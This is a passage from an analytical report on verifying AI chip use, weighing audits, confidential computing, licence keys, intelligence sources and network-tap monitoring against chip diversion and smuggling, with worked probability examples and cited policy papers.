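Whether the regulator should assume the worst depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wrongly trusting a diverter does 20 times as much harm as wrongly refusing an honest operator, the regulator should refuse whenever the chance of diversion is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It would refuse the operator if it had only the self-report, but accept the same operator after a clean audit.

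This changes if diverters leave the chips in question out of their records. If half of the 100 diverters do so, the audit misses those 50 and an average of 2.5 of the other 50. A cleared operator then has a 5.5% chance of being a diverter, and the regulator should still refuse.

| Share of diverters whose diverted chips lie outside the audit | Chance of diversion after a clean audit that catches 95% of the other diverters | The same if the audit catches all the others |
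|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If half of the diverters use undeclared chips, a perfect audit lowers the risk only from 5.5% to 5.3%. A careful diverter would also choose whichever route the audit misses. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part, though they add that someone could also combine several small violations.

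Smuggling often happens outside the declared stock. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the GPUs legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears, so a later auditor has no company to audit. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

A clean result also loses value with time. In a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia had inspected a data centre in Singapore and found everything in order, then returned a week or two later to find it empty. He did not name the site or give a source, so this is weak evidence. But if 1% of honest operators began diverting chips each month, the 0.6% risk would be back at 10% after ten months. This favours evidence that a regulator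 can collect continuously, such as signed replies from the chips.

Real audits also produce false accusations. If this one wrongly flagged 5% of honest operators, it would flag 45 of them along with 95 diverters, so about a third of those accused would be innocent. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, calls this the attribution problem. A hash mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If the inspector lets cheats blame malfunctions, the check stops deterring them, but if every mismatch counts as a violation, an agreement could collapse over technical faults. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

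An audit can be informative even if it is voluntary. Suppose no diverter would volunteer for one, but 90% of honest operators would. Then 100 diverters and 90 honest operators would refuse, so a refusal would raise the chance of diversion to 53%. If only half of the honest operators volunteered, a refusal would raise it to just 18%. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest where honest companies have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets.

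### How the experts reached their views

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in fields including computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. They asked the specialists to point out errors and omissions in the study's findings or to answer narrower technical questions. The interviews help check the study's reasoning but do not show how common any opinion is. RAND released the study as a working paper before formal peer review. It covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so it is of little use for smaller cases, such as a hospital worried about one server.

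Their conclusion goes against the claim. They outlined a plausible way round every obstacle they identified, and three of their six layers rely on people and need nothing from the chips. But a plausible outline is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived an attack, and how well the human sources would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* draws on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It concludes that TEEs could give regulators authentic figures, such as the number of operations a chip has performed, without relying on operators' honesty. If so, standardised confidential computing could solve the self-report problem for such figures. The paper adds that the signing key must exist only inside the TEE. A workshop like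 this is good at finding technical mistakes, but people who think the whole approach is hopeless are less likely to attend.

Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a consultancy's white paper, draws on a meeting of experts but does not attribute any statement to a particular expert. The firm discloses that it is a security consultant, approved by the US Commerce Department, for one of the GPU installations the paper cites. It has relevant experience but also a commercial interest in third-party checks.

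None of these works surveys a defined group on how likely each remedy is to succeed. The experts are few and know one another's work. Cankaya thanks Baker for comments, and Cankaya and Gloria Z, both supported by MIRI, thank a colleague, Aaron Scher. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

### Evidence that needs neither remedy

Satellite images, power use, purchase records and intelligence all provide information about AI chips without an audit or an attestation. Suppose three such sources each had an independent 50% chance of exposing an operator that diverts chips. Of 100 diverters, 12 or 13 would escape all three. The chance that an operator none of them flagged was diverting chips would be 1.4%, which is close to the result of a good audit.

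Real sources overlap, however, so they miss many of the same things. A small site with a false owner may not show up in satellite images, power data or purchase records. These sources also mostly show where large numbers of chips are, and reveal little about the chips' circuits or firmware.

Intelligence can reach further, but it usually helps only the government that collects it. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find such evidence harder to verify. An agency with an informant inside a data centre may be certain of a violation but unable to convince an ally without exposing the informant. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology asks whether American intelligence agencies are now best placed to make export enforcement credible. One reason is that the licence conditions for H200 chips are difficult to audit and enforce once the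 chips are in China.

Voluntary disclosure is patchy. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform, where developers share AI models. For more than 40% of them, it found no public sign of which chips the developers had used for training. The evidence for the rest comes mostly from the developers' own statements, and a chip's type does not show where it is or who owns it.

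Some uncertainty comes from policy rather than hidden facts. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that inconsistent American policy makes short- and medium-term decisions "deeply uncertain" for companies in the supply chain. A data-centre operator in Malaysia could pass every audit and still not know whether it will be allowed to buy chips next year.

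### Secrets, coercion and control of the keys

An audit may create new risks for the inspected company. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who the verifiers would be, why anyone should trust them and how they would protect the information they collect. They cite the 2016 San Bernardino case, in which the FBI demanded Apple's help unlocking a terrorism suspect's iPhone, then paid a contractor to break in before the court heard the dispute. The case therefore never settled whether the government could compel Apple to help. Bernabei and colleagues suspect an agency might similarly use chip checks to build a national database of who uses chips and where. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would allow something close to this for exported chips.

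They would have the chip record only limited information, such as whether a training run has passed a computing threshold, and not the training data. This helps only if the company can see exactly what information leaves its building and can stop anything else from leaving.

The risk of coercion is greater when the same mechanism can both check a chip and switch it off. Foster wants AI chips to need a licence that expires, perhaps every six months. A chip without a valid licence would not start. He openly describes this as leverage, because an operator who stopped reporting its activities would face questions at the next renewal. A foreign buyer could reasonably fear that a government would refuse to renew a licence for political reasons.

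Foster takes this fear seriously. He says that scientists he knows in Europe and Asia mistrust the American government to a degree he would never have believed. He proposes splitting the licensing key among six countries with important parts of the chip supply chain, so that any four could issue a licence. No single government could then cut off a buyer, though three acting together could, because the other three would be one short. This would reassure a buyer in France much more than one in China, since Foster would give shares of the key only to democracies. The split would not affect the separate root key that Nvidia uses to vouch for its chips.

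A regulator can avoid much of this risk by keeping checks separate from enforcement. Timed location checks and inventories both work on chips that nobody can switch off remotely. But a government could still use the information to plan sanctions against an owner, or press Nvidia to revoke a chip's certificate.

A common standard could also strengthen whichever company already meets it, probably Nvidia for now, judging by elsiejang1's survey. A regulator could reduce this advantage by specifying what a chip must prove, letting makers choose the method, and giving other companies time to catch up. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) recommends open-source roots of trust, so that distrustful states could check the designs for backdoors.

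A state that distrusts foreign keys can also buy domestic chips. Chinascope reported that Ding Ming, an executive at a Chinese medical AI company, said his firm was testing more of them after the H20 allegation. Beijing would then know more about what its companies run, while other governments would probably know less.

### The same tools for surveillance or privacy

Supporters of hardware checks argue that the alternative could be worse for privacy. CNAS (2024) warns that, without export controls, preventing malicious use of advanced AI could require an intrusive surveillance regime. A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers a less intrusive way to test a model. It runs the regulator's tests on the developer's model inside a protected area, without revealing the model to the regulator or the tests to the operator.

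Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the loss of personal privacy one of the worst ways AI governance could fail, but suspects that we do not have to choose between privacy and oversight. A service could pass every request through a safety filter inside a TEE without letting any employee read the requests. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs that use TEEs to keep users' AI requests private, so companies already have a commercial reason to solve many of the same technical problems. However, the same hardware could run a program that copies every request to the police. Attestation would show that this program was running, but the user would still need someone to examine the program and explain what it did.

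Gloria Z thinks auditing the hardware is the biggest problem. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* thinks the software is harder to audit, because the Linux kernel is much more complicated than the hardware. They argue that designers keep hardware simpler because they cannot update it after manufacture. Linux may be harder to understand, but anyone can read its source code and compare two copies exactly, whereas Nvidia's circuits are secret and comparing two chips means destroying them.

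The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, rejects comparisons between location checks and the Clipper chip. It points out that the software for a timed check needs no new hardware and cannot read what a chip computes. This is a good reply for the timed check alone, but it is less convincing for a tool such as Fleet Intelligence, whose readings of power use and utilisation could reveal something about the work even without access to any data.

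### Recording the traffic instead of trusting the chip

Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial makers of TEEs to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. He proposes a system that would collect its evidence outside the accelerators, so that these states would not need to trust the same chips.

Network taps would copy the data entering and leaving the AI servers and hash them. The operator would keep the data, and the verifier, for example a foreign government, would receive only the hashes. Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to feed the matching data into a sealed evaluation system inside its own data centre. That system would repeat the work and give only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the operator had used an approved model. If the operator had altered the data in the meantime, it would be caught because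 the hashes would no longer match.

Each side would use processors it trusts, and the two would compare results. The only parts both would have to trust are simple optical components, such as splitters that duplicate a beam of light. These contain no digital logic, so inspectors could check them much more easily than a GPU.

Random checks are well suited to finding forbidden jobs, because the sampling formula for altered chips applies equally to them. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day. He also assumes that a state would want to cheat secretly, so the chance of discovery only has to be high enough for the expected harm from exposure to outweigh what the state could gain.

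The proposal is still a working draft. Cankaya's goal is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. He calls his account of possible attacks under-developed. An attacker could practise in secret on a copy of the system, but would then have to get past every layer of the real one at once.

The system would also need extensive human inspection. Guards or sensors would have to monitor everyone entering the data centre, and inspectors would have to check the wiring and take random samples of components. It would replace audits of the GPU's circuits with audits of the building and simpler equipment. It could not find a data centre that the other side did not know about, so it would still need records of where chips had gone.

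Still, the proposal undermines the claim that rivals need both an audit of the AI chips and attestation from them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI hardware is insecure. The paper says it is unclear what would make rivals trust the hardware in a shared data centre, because any of the many suppliers might have added a weakness. Open-source processors are easier to check, but they are far slower than current AI chips.

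### Which unknowns need both remedies

Confidential computing adds almost no protection against hidden circuitry, and an audit would not be enough at present. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed defences against tampering from design to manufacture, found that no single technique gave enough protection, and recommended combining several. Network taps could help with a backdoor that sends data out of the building, because the data would have to pass a tap, but they would not reveal a Trojan set to disable the chip on a certain date.

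The claim is most convincing for firmware. A state that distrusts Nvidia needs someone to audit the code, and then repeated measurements to show that the audited version is still running. A company that trusts Nvidia but distrusts its cloud provider does not need the audit.

To find a chip, a regulator needs to time a signed reply from it, but the chip doesn't need a full TEE. If a chip never replies, the regulator has to trace it through sales records and inspections. Neither remedy proves who legally owns a chip or who controls a shell company, so regulators will need ordinary investigations whichever remedy they adopt.

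Whether anyone can verify what a chip computes depends mostly on who is asking. A domestic regulator that trusts the maker could in principle rely on attestation for declared work. Rival states could not. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* warns that a state could tamper with the supply chain and make its chips produce false logs without anyone noticing. Rivals would therefore need to audit the hardware as well, or collect evidence outside the chip, as Cankaya proposes. All of these checks miss undeclared work unless someone has counted the chips. Even the domestic regulator would have to wait, because on-chip metering of computation and proof-of-training protocols still need research, according to Ansari.
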